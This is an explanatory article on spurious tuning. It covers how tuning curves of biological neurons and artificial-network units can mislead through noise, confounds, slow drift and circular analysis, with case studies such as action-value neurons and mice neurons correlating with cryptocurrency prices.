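# Spurious tuning: how the tuning curve of a single unit can mislead about what the unit computes

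## What a tuning curve is and what people infer from it

A tuning curve is a graph that shows how strongly a single unit responds, on average, to different values of one feature of its input. The unit can be a neuron in a brain, an artificial neuron in a trained network, or a learned feature that researchers extract from a network's activity. Neuroscientists have drawn tuning curves for the orientation of lines, the pitch of tones and the position of an animal in a room, and people who study artificial networks have adopted the practice. Researchers usually go on to infer the unit's function from the curve. They call a unit that responds most to vertical lines a vertical-line detector, and they conclude that a unit that responds most to pictures of dogs recognises dogs. This inference can go wrong in several ways, and each needs its own check.

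### Measuring the curve

An experimenter places an electrode beside a neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. The experimenter shows the animal a bar of light at one orientation, counts the neuron's spikes (the electrical pulses it sends) and divides by the duration of the stimulus to get a firing rate. This is repeated several times at each orientation and with a blank screen. Averaging the repeats and subtracting the blank rate leaves the firing that the bar adds to the neuron's ongoing activity. *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* (Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser, 2014) describes this procedure and the usual ways of summarising its result. Here is an invented neuron, with four one-second presentations per orientation and a blank rate of 2 spikes per second.

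| Orientation | Spikes on each presentation | Mean rate | Mean minus blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5, 8, 4, 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 30° | 12, 17, 15, 12 | 14 | 12 |
| 60° | 25, 19, 23, 21 | 22 | 20 |
| 90° | 16, 11, 13, 16 | 14 | 12 |
| 120° | 7, 4, 8, 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 150° | 3, 6, 2, 5 | 4 | 2 |

If s is the feature and r is the unit's activity, the tuning curve is f(s) = E[r | s], the expected activity given the value of the feature. The last column estimates this at six points, minus the blank rate. The preferred stimulus is the value of s at which the curve peaks, here 60°, though the word "preferred" is only a convention. The tuning width is how far one can turn the bar from that orientation before the response falls to half its peak. Here the peak is 20, and straight lines between the measured points reach 10 at about 38° on either side of the peak.

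Selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to some inputs than to others, expressed as an index. A common one for orientation compares the preferred angle with the angle perpendicular to it:

OI = (R_pref − R_orth) / R_pref = (20 − 2) / 20 = 0.90

Many papers divide by the sum of the two responses instead, which gives 18/22, or 0.82. Another index treats each response as an arrow pointing at twice the stimulus angle, so that 0° and 180°, which are the same orientation, coincide. It adds the arrows and divides the length of the result by the total response:

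1 − circular variance = |Σ R(θ_k) exp(2iθ_k)| / Σ R(θ_k) = 26/54 = 0.48

This last index reaches 1 only if the unit responds to a single orientation, so it mixes selectivity with tuning width. It is still used, for instance in *Functional architecture for speed tuning in primary visual cortex of carnivores*. The same neuron thus scores 0.90, 0.82 or 0.48 depending on the formula, and anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check which formula each paper used.

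A worse problem with the first formula is that noise can make an untuned neuron look tuned. Mazurek and colleagues simulated a neuron with no orientation selectivity, gave it ten noisy trials per direction, and measured an OI of 0.58. The index treats the largest measured response as the preferred one, and noise will make one average the largest even when the neuron has no preference. A second model neuron, with a true OI of 0.77 and the same noise, had a measured OI of 0.83. So the index works well enough on strongly tuned neurons but can greatly overstate the tuning of others. The arrow index gave the untuned neuron a small value, much closer to the truth.

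The average in f(s) also hides how individual neurons behave on single trials. Mark Humphries, in The Transmitter's *Averaging is a convenient fiction of neuroscience*, points out that a downstream neuron receives spikes as they arrive, not their mean over repeats. His example is a theory of decision-making that grew out of recordings in monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. Averaged over trials and neurons, activity in one cortical area ramped up smoothly as evidence came in. When researchers looked at individual neurons, most did not ramp, and some of those that did increase their firing seemed to jump in one step on single trials. Researchers still disagree about steps and ramps, but many of the neurons did not show the smooth ramp seen in the average.

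### The same measurement on artificial units

The same procedure also works on artificial units. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* applies it to the units of an artificial network, using striped gratings at 5° intervals and the same formula for circular variance. An ordinary image network responds identically each time it processes the same image, so researchers can average over different images that share a value of s, without repeating any of them.

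Researchers often don't know which feature to vary, but they can search for a unit's preferred stimulus directly. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes one such method, activation maximisation, which synthesises an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. In an image classifier, the method produces edges for units in the early layers. For units in the middle layers it produces complicated textures, many of which are hard to describe in words, and for units in the final layer it produces something like the object they represent.

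For language models the usual tool is cruder. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, record the unit's activity at every token (a word or piece of a word), and list the passages where it was highest. A person or another language model reads the list and writes a label, say "legal citations". The unit may be a neuron, but single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, and so researchers also use sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the activity of the first from a few active parts. It approximates the activity vector x as

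x ≈ b + Σ a_i d_i

where b is a constant and only a few of the numbers a_i differ from zero for any given input. Each direction d_i is a sparse autoencoder feature, and its strength a_i takes the place of r. (The word "feature" does double duty here, since s is a feature of the input and d_i is a feature of the network's activity.)

A list of top-activating examples differs from a tuning curve because it shows only inputs for which r is near its maximum, while the curve gives the average r at each value of s. Suppose all twenty of a unit's strongest passages mention bridges. The unit may still be inactive for most passages about bridges, and something different may drive it at the middling values it takes far more often. To get a tuning curve, someone would have to collect passages with and without bridges, chosen without regard to the unit, and compare its average response to each group.

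### Three claims from one curve

The statement "this neuron codes for orientation" combines three claims. The first, dependence, is that the unit's activity varies with the feature, here orientation. The second, attribution, is that the activity varies because of that feature rather than something else that changes along with it. The third, use, is that later stages of the brain or network use the activity as information about the feature. Only the third concerns the unit's computational role, which is what its output contributes to later processing and to behaviour.

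Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, make similar distinctions using information theory. They start with the mutual information I(s; r), the amount by which knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the response, or the reverse. Dividing this by the total uncertainty about the feature, H(s), gives sensitivity, or how well one could read the feature off the response. Dividing it by the total uncertainty about the response, H(r), gives specificity, or how much of the variation in the response the feature explains. A tuning curve that truly rises and falls shows only that both are above zero, meaning that the response and the feature are statistically dependent.

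For attribution, let n stand for some other property of the input. The tuning curve silently averages over it:

f(s) = Σ_n p(n | s) E[r | s, n]

The curve can therefore change with s either because the response itself, E[r | s, n], depends on s, or because the response depends only on n and the mix of n in the experiment shifts with s. Pohl and colleagues illustrate this with an experimenter who looks for a neural response to ripeness using a variety of apple that tends to be red when ripe. Suppose a unit fires at 20 spikes per second to red apples and 5 to green ones, regardless of ripeness, and 90% of the ripe apples but only 10% of the unripe ones are red. The tuning curve for ripeness is then 18.5 for ripe apples and 6.5 for unripe ones. With a variety in which half the apples are red at either stage, both values become 12.5 and the tuning disappears. The general test is whether the response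 still carries information about s when n is held fixed, that is, whether I(s; r | n) is above zero.

No curve of this kind can show that the brain uses the unit's response, however carefully the experimenter chose the apples. Use implies causation, and Pohl and colleagues describe how a response can mislead without it. Activity may spill over from an area that processes ripeness into a neighbouring area that does not. The neighbour's activity would track ripeness and even predict whether the participant eats the apple, yet contribute nothing to the choice. To test for use, one has to trace where the unit's output goes (its projective field) or interfere with the unit and watch what changes. Even an interference that changes behaviour shows only that the unit matters, not exactly what it contributes.

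Orientation tuning in V1 is about the best-studied tuning there is, but even there the evidence for the three claims differs in strength. Dependence is beyond doubt. On attribution, Pohl and colleagues report that a neuron's preferred orientation and tuning width mostly stay the same when stimulus contrast changes, but the height of its curve does not. An intermediate response from one neuron could therefore come from a low-contrast bar at the preferred orientation or a high-contrast bar at a different one, and it takes a population of neurons to tell the two apart. As for use, the evidence includes an experiment in which the activity of single V1 neurons predicted, better than chance, which orientation a monkey would report on trials where the stimulus contained none. This suggests that the report relies on these neurons, but an unrecorded source could drive both the neurons and the report.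 How later areas read orientation out of V1 is still an open question.

Spurious tuning is measured tuning that suggests a computational role the unit does not have. The inference from curve to role can fail in four ways. First, the unit may not depend on the feature at all, and the curve may reflect only noise or slow drift that happens to line up with it. Second, the unit may be driven by a confound, a variable that accompanies the tested feature, as colour does in the apple example. Third, the dependence may hold for the stimuli in the experiment but not for others, because the experiment covered only a small part of n. Fourth, the dependence may be real, general and correctly attributed, but no later stage uses it in the way the label implies. Repeating the experiment on the same unit will usually expose a peak caused by noise, but it will reproduce a curve that has any of the other three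 problems.

Researchers may not keep these claims apart in their own vocabulary. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers about imaginary brain recordings. Some participants learned only that a brain area responded to faces. Others also learned that the area belonged to a wider network and had a function in it. The two groups did not detectably differ in how readily they would say that the area "represents" faces. In both cases, neuroscientists and psychologists were on average noncommittal about that word and much more willing to say that the area "responds". The finding seems to reflect a vague concept of representation more than a confident mistake.

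### How the inference became a habit

The language of detectors is older than the best-known tuning curves. In 1953 Horace Barlow recorded from the frog's retina and found cells that responded over a patch about the size of a fly at striking distance. He found it hard to avoid concluding that they "act as fly detectors" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Feature detection (nervous system)*). Six years later *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, by Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, turned the idea into a method. The experimenter finds the stimulus that causes the largest activity in one nerve fibre, then finds which aspect of it matters, such that changing anything else makes little difference. The second step checks whether the response has been attributed to the right aspect, and later users of preferred stimuli have often skipped it. The group was also open about going from a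 response to a name. They wrote that a fibre measures how much of its most exciting quality a stimulus contains, "naming that quality", and admitted they were tempted to call some fibres "bug perceivers" (the passage is reproduced in Active Archives' *A system for detecting an accessible bug*). In *Pattern recognition and the responses of sensory neurons*, Barlow (1969) recalled that neither he nor Keffer Hartline, who had both worked on the same cells, believed much of this at first. By then he was describing the cells as performing "feature extraction", a term from engineering.

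David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found orientation tuning by accident. In 1958, after hours on one cell in a cat's visual cortex, they slid a black dot into their projecting instrument and the cell, in Hubel's words, "went off like a machine gun", as *The life of the cortical column* recounts. They noticed that the dot was confounded with the faint line cast by the edge of its glass slide, and worked out that the cell was responding to the line. In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962), they described 303 cells and classed 233 of them as "simple". Many simple cells responded best to a narrow slit of light, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees was usually enough to greatly reduce or abolish their response.

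These results were so influential partly because there was little else to go on. Wurtz, who was a psychology student at the time, recalls in *Recounting the impact of Hubel and Wiesel* (2009) that there had been a century of careful observations on visual perception, but almost nothing was known about the cortical neurons behind it. Hubel and Wiesel also proposed a wiring diagram in which cells with round receptive fields (the patches of the visual field that affect a cell) feed a simple cell, and simple cells feed a "complex" cell that tolerates shifts in position. This was a good hypothesis about how the output of tuned cells is used to produce the responses of the next cells, but it was easy to think that the tuning had proved it.

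In a 1972 paper, Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception, which held that what we perceive should be explained at the level of single cells' activity. He expected a modest number of highly selective cells to represent an object together, and *Horace Barlow* (2021), a tribute to him, notes that he argued against "pontifical cells", which would each stand for one object. Even so, the doctrine gave researchers a reason to treat a cell's preferred stimulus as its meaning.

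Researchers brought the habit to artificial networks along with the methods. Barrett and colleagues compare the class-specific units at the end of an image classifier with "concept cells" in the human brain, which respond to one individual or object across very different pictures, and researchers have long spoken of "object detectors" inside vision networks. The name is fair for a unit in the final layer, because the designers take the network's answer from that unit. A unit several layers earlier can respond just as convincingly to pictures of dogs but have no such connection to the answer "dog".

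## Tuning that comes from slow drift

A unit can seem tuned to a feature it has no connection with if both change slowly during a recording. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives an example from a task in which a mouse sees stimuli on its left or right. Stimuli are more likely on one side for about a hundred trials, then on the other. If the session begins with a left block and the electrode happens to move at the end of it, a neuron could drop out of the recording and have spikes only in that first block. A standard test would find a strong correlation between the neuron's firing and the block, and an experimenter might conclude that it codes for the side where the mouse should expect the stimulus.

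The statistician Udny Yule called such results "nonsense correlations" in 1926. His example was an apparent link between mortality rates and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England (Harris, *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, 2020). Economists have written about the problem for decades, but neuroscientists paid it little attention until the late 2010s.

### Why drifting signals correlate

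Firing rates drift because electrodes move and animals get tired, bored or full, so a neuron that fires a lot on one trial often fires a lot on the next. Its firing rate has high autocorrelation, meaning that it is similar to itself a short time later. Many features that experimenters study, such as running speed or the reward an animal has learned to expect, also drift.

Standard tests treat trials as independent. For two unrelated series of n trials, they take the sample correlation r to have a variance of about 1/n, so with 200 trials any r beyond ±0.14 counts as significant. If both series drift, the variance is larger. In long series it is roughly

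Var(r) ≈ (1/n) × [1 + 2 Σ ρ_x(k) ρ_y(k)]

where ρ_x(k) and ρ_y(k) are the autocorrelations of the two series at a lag of k trials, and the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose both autocorrelations are 0.95 at a lag of one trial, 0.95² at two, 0.95³ at three. The bracket then comes to about 19.5, which means that 200 trials are worth only about ten independent ones. Correlations beyond ±0.14 now turn up by chance about two times in three, when the test is supposed to allow one in twenty. Both signals have to drift for this to happen. If the feature has no autocorrelation, every product in the sum is zero and the test works as advertised.

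Collecting more trials doesn't solve the problem. In this example the bracket stays at 19.5 however long the session lasts, so the error rate doesn't change. If the signals are random walks, which take a random step from their last value on each trial and have no tendency to return, the error rate rises with more trials. The correlation between two independent random walks is typically around 0.5 in size at any length, but the cut-off for significance falls from 0.14 at 200 trials to 0.07 at 800, so more unrelated pairs pass the test.

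*Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) shows how large the effect can be in real recordings. Meijer took public data on 40,010 neurons from 58 mice watching visual stimuli, computed each neuron's firing rate minute by minute, and compared it with the prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum at the time. About 70% of the neurons correlated significantly with each currency, compared with 4.9% for a list of random numbers. About a third of the neurons still correlated with cryptocurrency prices under a much stricter threshold that allowed for the number of tests.

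One reviewer, whose comments appear with Martinez Vergara (2021), *Can a mouse understand the crypto market?*, objected that neuroscientists almost never use time bins as long as 60 seconds. The final version of the paper therefore adds an analysis with 500 windows of 300 milliseconds, scattered through each session like ordinary trials. About 60% of neurons still passed the significance test. Meijer then filtered the price curves. Removing their slow trends greatly reduced the number of significant neurons, while removing the faster fluctuations slightly increased it, so the slow trends were the main cause.

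### The action-value neurons

The same error can mislead people when its result is more plausible than a neuron that codes for Bitcoin. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) argued that this may have happened in research on how animals learn from reward. A popular theory holds that an animal keeps an estimate of the reward to expect from each action, called its action value, and tends to choose the action with the higher value. Several groups had recorded from the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in learning and choice, and reported that 10 to 40% of its neurons represented action values.

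Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a typical experiment of this kind. A learner chooses repeatedly between two actions over four blocks of trials, which come in random order. The chances of reward for the two actions are 0.1 and 0.5 in one block, 0.9 and 0.5 in another, then 0.5 and 0.9, and 0.5 and 0.1. A block ends once the learner has picked the better action more than 14 times in 20 consecutive trials, and a whole session takes about 174 trials. After each choice the learner updates the value of the action it took:

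Q(t+1) = Q(t) + α [R(t) − Q(t)]

Here R is 1 if the learner got a reward and 0 if not, and the learning rate α is 0.1. The value of the other action stays the same. Each Q is therefore a running average of past rewards, and it drifts by construction.

Researchers can't observe these values in a real experiment, so they fit the learning model to the animal's choices and use it to estimate Q₁ and Q₂ on every trial. They then regress each neuron's spike counts on both. If exactly one of the two coefficients is significant (a t-value beyond about ±2), they label the neuron an action-value neuron. With two tests at the 5% level, a little under 10% of unrelated neurons should get the label by chance.

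Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated 20,000 neurons whose activity had nothing to do with the task. Each neuron's firing rate started at 2.5 spikes per second and took a small random step on every trial, with a standard deviation of 0.1. When they paired these random-walk neurons with action values from the simulated learner, the standard analysis labelled 42% of them as action-value neurons. It also labelled 42% of simulated neurons that did follow an action value, missing the rest because spike counts are noisy. The share of labelled neurons therefore could not be used to distinguish a population that coded for value from one that only drifted.

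Real neurons do not follow a perfect random walk, so Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein repeated the analysis on actual recordings, again paired with action values from unrelated simulations. The standard method falsely labelled neurons as representing action values about as often as published studies had reported such neurons. It labelled 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, and 43% of neurons from two parts of the rat basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. The rats in the basal ganglia recordings were learning from rewards, but the simulated values were unrelated to their sessions.

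A reviewer asked whether true action-value neurons might show larger effects. In their reply, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein reported that action values explained more of the variance in the random-walk neurons than in true action-value neurons. When they made the random steps five times larger, the unrelated action values explained over a quarter of the variance in 31% of the neurons. A strong correlation therefore doesn't rule out spurious tuning.

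Some earlier studies had tried to guard against this problem. One shuffled the spike counts within each block, and another added the neuron's spikes on previous trials to the regression. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that both methods still mislabelled too many unrelated neurons. Discarding any neuron whose firing differed between two blocks with the same reward probabilities also left too many false labels. Repeating all four blocks, which doubled the length of the experiment, did not reduce the share of false labels.

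They proposed a permutation test that asks more of a neuron. If it really follows the animal's action values, it should follow those of its own session better than those of other sessions. The test works like this:

1. Regress the neuron's spike counts on the estimated action values from its own session and record the t-values.
2. Regress the same spike counts on the estimated action values from many other sessions.
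3. Find the range that holds 95% of the t-values from those other sessions. Because of the drift, this range is wider than ±2.
4. Count the neuron as significant only if the t-value from its own session falls outside that range.

The permutation test reduced the share of random-walk neurons labelled as action-value neurons to about 10%, the level expected by chance. Among simulated neurons that truly followed an action value, the share fell from 42% to 29%. In the basal ganglia recordings, with action values from the rats' own sessions, the ordinary regression labelled 32% of neurons at a threshold of p < 0.01, and the permutation test labelled 3.6%. Two tests at that threshold would label about 2% by chance.

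This large drop does not prove that the striatum has no action-value neurons. The reviewers worried that the test misses 70% of true value neurons. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein replied that the standard method already missed about 60% of the same neurons, and that no one should call a neuron task-related if its activity fits other sessions just as well as its own. A second objection was that the recordings came from the nucleus accumbens (the lower part of the striatum) and the neighbouring ventral pallidum, where the original study had found weak action-value coding. Most of the published claims concerned the upper, or dorsal, striatum, for which Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein could not get the raw data.

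### Controls and their assumptions

The permutation test is one of several that rely on surrogate data. These are artificial or mismatched data that keep the statistics of the real data, including the drift, but break the link under test. If the real data show a stronger relationship than nearly all the surrogates do, drift alone is an unlikely explanation.

Harris explains that such a comparison is necessary because a session with slow drift is closer to a single observation than to hundreds. On this account, two signals are related only if the relationship holds across repeats of the whole experiment, not just across the time points of one session. In one simulation, Harris generated ten drifting neurons and an independent behavioural variable over 200 trials, and a standard regression found a significant relationship in all 1,000 runs.

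Harris's preferred solution is the pseudosession. Suppose a computer chose the sequence of left and right blocks at random before the experiment. The experimenter runs the same program again to generate a pseudosession, a new sequence that the animal never saw, and measures how well the neural activity predicts it. The experimenter does this 999 times and compares the scores with the score for the real sequence. If 9 of the 999 pseudosessions score at least as high as the real sequence, then p = (1 + 9)/(1 + 999) = 0.01. The neural data are left unchanged, so the experimenter doesn't have to model their drift. The test is valid with any measure of association, and the only risk of a bad choice is missing real effects. In Harris's simulations the false-positive rate was correct.

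The main alternatives rest on different assumptions.

| Control | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial order | The feature on one trial does not depend on earlier trials | The analysis uses learned values, which drift even when the trials are in random order |
| Pseudosessions | The experimenter drew the feature at random by a known rule | The feature depends on the animal's own behaviour |
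| Session permutation | Sessions are independent and interchangeable | Something else varies from session to session and affects both signals; real effects are hard to detect if all sessions follow a similar schedule |
| Linear shift | One of the signals has no consistent trend from the start of a session to its end | Both signals change in the same direction in every session |
| Phase randomisation | The signal is stationary and its end joins smoothly onto its beginning | Activity ends at a different level from where it began, or jumps |
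| Autoregressive terms | A few previous trials account for all the dependence between trials | Drift lasts longer than those few trials, or a neuron drops out |

Randomising the order of trials removes the problem, because the feature no longer drifts. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a version of their task in which colour cues, shown in random order, each mark one of four pairs of reward probabilities. After 200 trials of learning, they regressed spike counts on the true reward probabilities over the next 200. This correctly labelled 59% of the true action-value neurons and falsely labelled only 8.5% of the random-walk neurons, in line with chance. When they used the learner's estimated values instead, the false labels returned, because those estimates still change slowly as the learner gains experience. The design also can't be used to study the early stages of learning, which many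 of these experiments are meant to investigate.

Pseudosessions can fail when the animal influences what happens next. In the simulated learning task, a block ends once the learner has mastered it, so redrawing the block lengths without regard to its choices would produce sessions that could not have happened. Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, partly solve this by redrawing only what could have been different given everything the subject did and every reward it received. In their example, a subject presses a button for reward, and a stimulus appears after the subject has refrained from pressing for a random time between half a second and a second. The test redraws that waiting time within the range where the same presses would have earned the same rewards. It flagged 997 of 1,000 simulated sessions in which the subject responded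 to the stimulus. When the subject could not see the stimulus but had a clever pressing strategy, it flagged 45, close to the 50 expected at a 5% threshold. The method can't be used if correct choices always earn a reward and wrong ones never do, because the choices and rewards then determine which stimulus appeared, leaving nothing to redraw.

For behaviour that the experimenter doesn't control, Harris recommends session permutation, which pairs the neural data from each session with behaviour from another. It needs at least five sessions and cannot rule out a common cause. If recording quality and the animal's performance both get worse from day to day, for example, the two will correlate across sessions. Meijer tried a version of session permutation on the cryptocurrency data, comparing each neuron with price curves from 1,000 other times in 2019 and 2020, and the share of significant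 neurons fell from about 70% to 5.6%. Shuffling the individual minutes of the price curve, a more common control, only reduced the share to 41.5%, because shuffling removes the drift that the control needs to preserve.

Researchers who have only one session can use the linear shift test. They take the middle part of one signal and slide the other past it, up to N steps in either direction, to see whether the true alignment gives the strongest association. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, proves that this works if one of the signals is stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same at every point in the session. Among any N + 1 neighbouring alignments, at most one can have a stronger association than every other alignment within N steps of it. If the signals are unrelated, the true alignment is no more likely than its neighbours to be that one,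 so the chance of a false positive is at most 1/(N + 1), or 5% when N = 19. The test with this guarantee has half the statistical power of a less cautious version. In the cryptocurrency data, 4.2% of neurons remained significant under the linear shift test.

Phase randomisation builds surrogates from a single signal by breaking the spike counts down into sine waves, shifting each wave by a random amount without changing its strength, and adding the waves up again. Each surrogate has the same mix of slow and fast changes as the original, but in different places. However, the method treats the recording as a loop. If a neuron fires at 10 spikes per second at the start and 2 at the end, the loop contains a sudden jump, whose energy is spread over the whole surrogate as fast fluctuations. The surrogates are then rougher than the real data and predict a drifting variable less well, which makes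 the real neuron's relationship to that variable look stronger than chance. In Harris's simulations, this led to many more false positives than the linear shift test. Rotating the recording, so that its end comes before its beginning, also gave too many false positives, because it puts the jump in the middle of the data.

Autoregressive terms are the neuron's spike counts on earlier trials, added to the regression to try to account for the drift. They can work if the drift is simple. But a neuron that disappears from the recording halfway through a session does not behave like a smooth process with a short memory, and Harris found that adding these terms still left too many false positives.

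Cross-validation, which tests a model on data not used to fit it, does not reliably prevent spurious tuning from drift when both sets of data come from the same session, because the same slow trend runs through both. When Harris held out random trials, drifting neurons seemed to predict an unrelated behavioural variable in 100% of simulations. Holding out whole stretches of the session reduced this to 54% for a variable that switched in blocks and 92% for one that changed continuously. Predicting later trials only from earlier ones solved the problem for the block variable (1%) but not for the continuous one (61%).

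### The reply and the remaining dispute

Some of the researchers whose work Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had criticised reanalysed their own data. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (Shin, Jang and colleagues, 2021) uses recordings from eight brain areas in 27 rats, which ran a two-armed maze over 383 sessions. Each session had four blocks of about 40 trials, and the better arm switched with each new block.

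Shin and colleagues used four surrogate-data tests. One was session permutation. Another, which they called a pseudosession test, simulated new behaviour with a learning model fitted to each rat. This differs from Harris's method because a rat's choices don't follow a rule that the experimenter knows, so the test is reliable only if the model describes those choices well. The other two tests were phase randomisation and a variant of it that preserves the original distribution of spike counts. The researchers first tried all four on simulated neurons with no relation to value, and each gave the expected false-positive rate of about 5%.

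On the real data, both kinds of phase randomisation and the pseudosession test found significantly more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum, the outer part of the upper striatum. Session permutation found fewer, but still more than chance in several areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex, the hippocampus and parts of the striatum. The evidence was stronger for chosen value, the value of the action the rat had just taken. All four tests detected chosen-value signals in all eight areas around the time the rat learned whether it had won a reward.

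Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation is too strict for experiments like theirs, in which the better arm switched sides about every 40 trials in every session. Two sessions that began with the same better arm therefore have similar action values throughout, and two that began with opposite arms have values that are close to mirror images. A neuron that truly follows value in its own session will also correlate, positively or negatively, with the values from many other sessions, so it may fail a test that uses those values as surrogates. The pseudosessions in their study copy the block structure of the real session and have the same weakness. Shin and colleagues therefore consider phase randomisation the more accurate test for block designs.

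Phase randomisation is not safe, even though the argument about strictness is sound. Harris found that the method produces far too many false positives, while Shin and colleagues found that it produces the right number, probably because they tested it on different kinds of drift. Harris's neurons had slow changes of level that could last for the rest of the session. In the neurons that Shin and colleagues simulated, the correlation between underlying rates was 0.8 from one trial to the next, but fell to about 0.1 after ten trials and 0.01 after twenty, which is a short time compared with a block of 40 trials. Even ordinary regression gave false positives for only a little over 10% of these neurons, against a nominal 5%, so they were a fairly easy test.

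The reviewers had noted that the simulated neurons matched the real ones only in the correlation between neighbouring trials, and asked for a closer match at longer lags. Shin and colleagues answered that they had tried and failed to build a model that reproduced the autocorrelation of their recordings, probably because real neurons drift on many timescales at once. The reviewers had also rejected an earlier version of the analysis as "a narrow rebuttal", because it compared the total number of significant neurons with an inflated baseline and gave no trustworthy p-value for any single neuron. They suggested phase randomisation, though their own trial of it showed a slight distortion from the ends of the recording.

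The session permutation results are therefore the best evidence that some of the action-value signals are more than drift. The test does not require a model of how neurons drift, and the flaw that Shin and colleagues identified would make it miss real signals rather than produce false ones. The number of such neurons is still very uncertain, because the higher counts come from tests that may be too lenient. It is also unclear what the neurons that pass the test encode, because a neuron that tracks the probability of choosing an action will also correlate with that action's value.

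## Tuning that comes from selecting units on the same data

Noise can produce a convincing tuning curve even when nothing drifts and the trials are independent. This happens when researchers use the same data to choose which units to study, find each unit's preferred stimulus and draw the curve. Neuroscientists call this practice circular analysis, or double dipping. It also made the untuned neuron that Mazurek and colleagues simulated look selective.

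### How noise becomes a peak

Suppose a researcher shows ten stimuli to 10,000 units whose responses are pure noise. Every true tuning curve is flat, but each measured mean differs from the true mean by a random error. The highest of ten such errors is 1.54 standard errors on average. Since the errors average zero, the other nine average −0.17. If the researcher shifts every curve to put its peak at the centre and then averages the curves, the result has a peak 1.54 standard errors above the true mean, and every other point is about 0.17 below it. Adding units makes the average curve smoother but doesn't shrink the peak. With 10,000 units, the error bar on the peak would be about 0.006 on the same scale.

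Researchers usually discard untuned units first, commonly with an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether a unit's mean responses to the stimuli differ by more than noise would explain. At a threshold of p = 0.01, about 100 of the 10,000 noise units will pass. These are the units whose mean responses differ most by chance, so their average bump is higher, at about 2.6 standard errors.

Choosing the peak on half of the trials and plotting the other half removes the bump. The noise in the second half is independent of the choice, so the expected height at the chosen stimulus is zero. This works only if the second half was not used to choose the units either. The table gives the expected results for pure noise, in standard errors of a mean over all trials, assuming enough trials to estimate the noise level accurately.

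| Data used to choose units | Data used to find the peak | Data plotted | Height at the peak | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all units kept) | All trials | All trials | 1.54 | −0.17 |
| All trials | All trials | All trials | 2.6 | −0.29 |
| All trials | First half | Second half | 1.5 | −0.16 |
| First half | First half | Second half | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who tests for tuning on all trials and only then splits the data still gets a bump of 1.5. A noise unit usually passes the test only if its errors have the same direction in both halves, so the halves are no longer independent.

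### Circular analysis in neuroscience

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) showed that this mistake can create an entire finding. The study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels that responded differently to any two conditions at p < 0.001, using all the data, including the runs later used for testing. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the type of object and the volunteer's task with over 90% accuracy.

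Random numbers put through the same steps gave equally high accuracy. When the researchers chose voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance (50%). In the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so the original result had been spurious. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, still above chance, so that result was real but had been inflated.

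Stricter statistics at the selection stage don't solve the problem. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for the number of voxels, and then compared A with B in the same data. The difference was significant at p < 0.05 in 20 of 100 runs, instead of the expected 5 or so. The correction had ensured that the region was real, but voxels at its edge were still included because noise had raised their response to A.

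Of 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think all of these papers were wrong, since the distortion could be small or irrelevant to the main claim. But they called circularity "the error that beautifies results", which gives authors and journals little reason to look for it.

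Sorting cells on the same data has the same effect as selecting them. Studies of memory and timing often plot one row per cell, with time running from left to right and colour showing the cell's average firing rate, scaled to its own maximum. When the rows are sorted by the time of each cell's peak, a bright diagonal band appears, as if the cells fired one after another. Noise produces the same band, because every row has a maximum somewhere and the sorting lines the maxima up. If the noise is smooth in time, the band even has a natural-looking width. To check the sequence, the researcher can order the cells by their peaks on one half of the trials and plot the other half in that order, where a diagonal will appear only if the sequence repeats.

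Grouping cells by their own activity can also mislead. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study in which a treatment has no overall effect on firing rates. The researchers then split the neurons by their activity before the treatment, and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter. Noise alone could produce this result, since a neuron that was quiet by chance in the first measurement will probably be more active in the second.

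### The dispute over number units

The best-documented argument about selection in artificial networks concerns units that seem to be tuned to the number of objects in an image. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a network to classify objects in photographs, then showed it 336 images of dots. The images came in three sets, each with seven images for each of sixteen numbers between 1 and 30. The dots in one set were all about the same size, those in another had a constant total area and density, and those in the third had mixed shapes within an outline of constant size.

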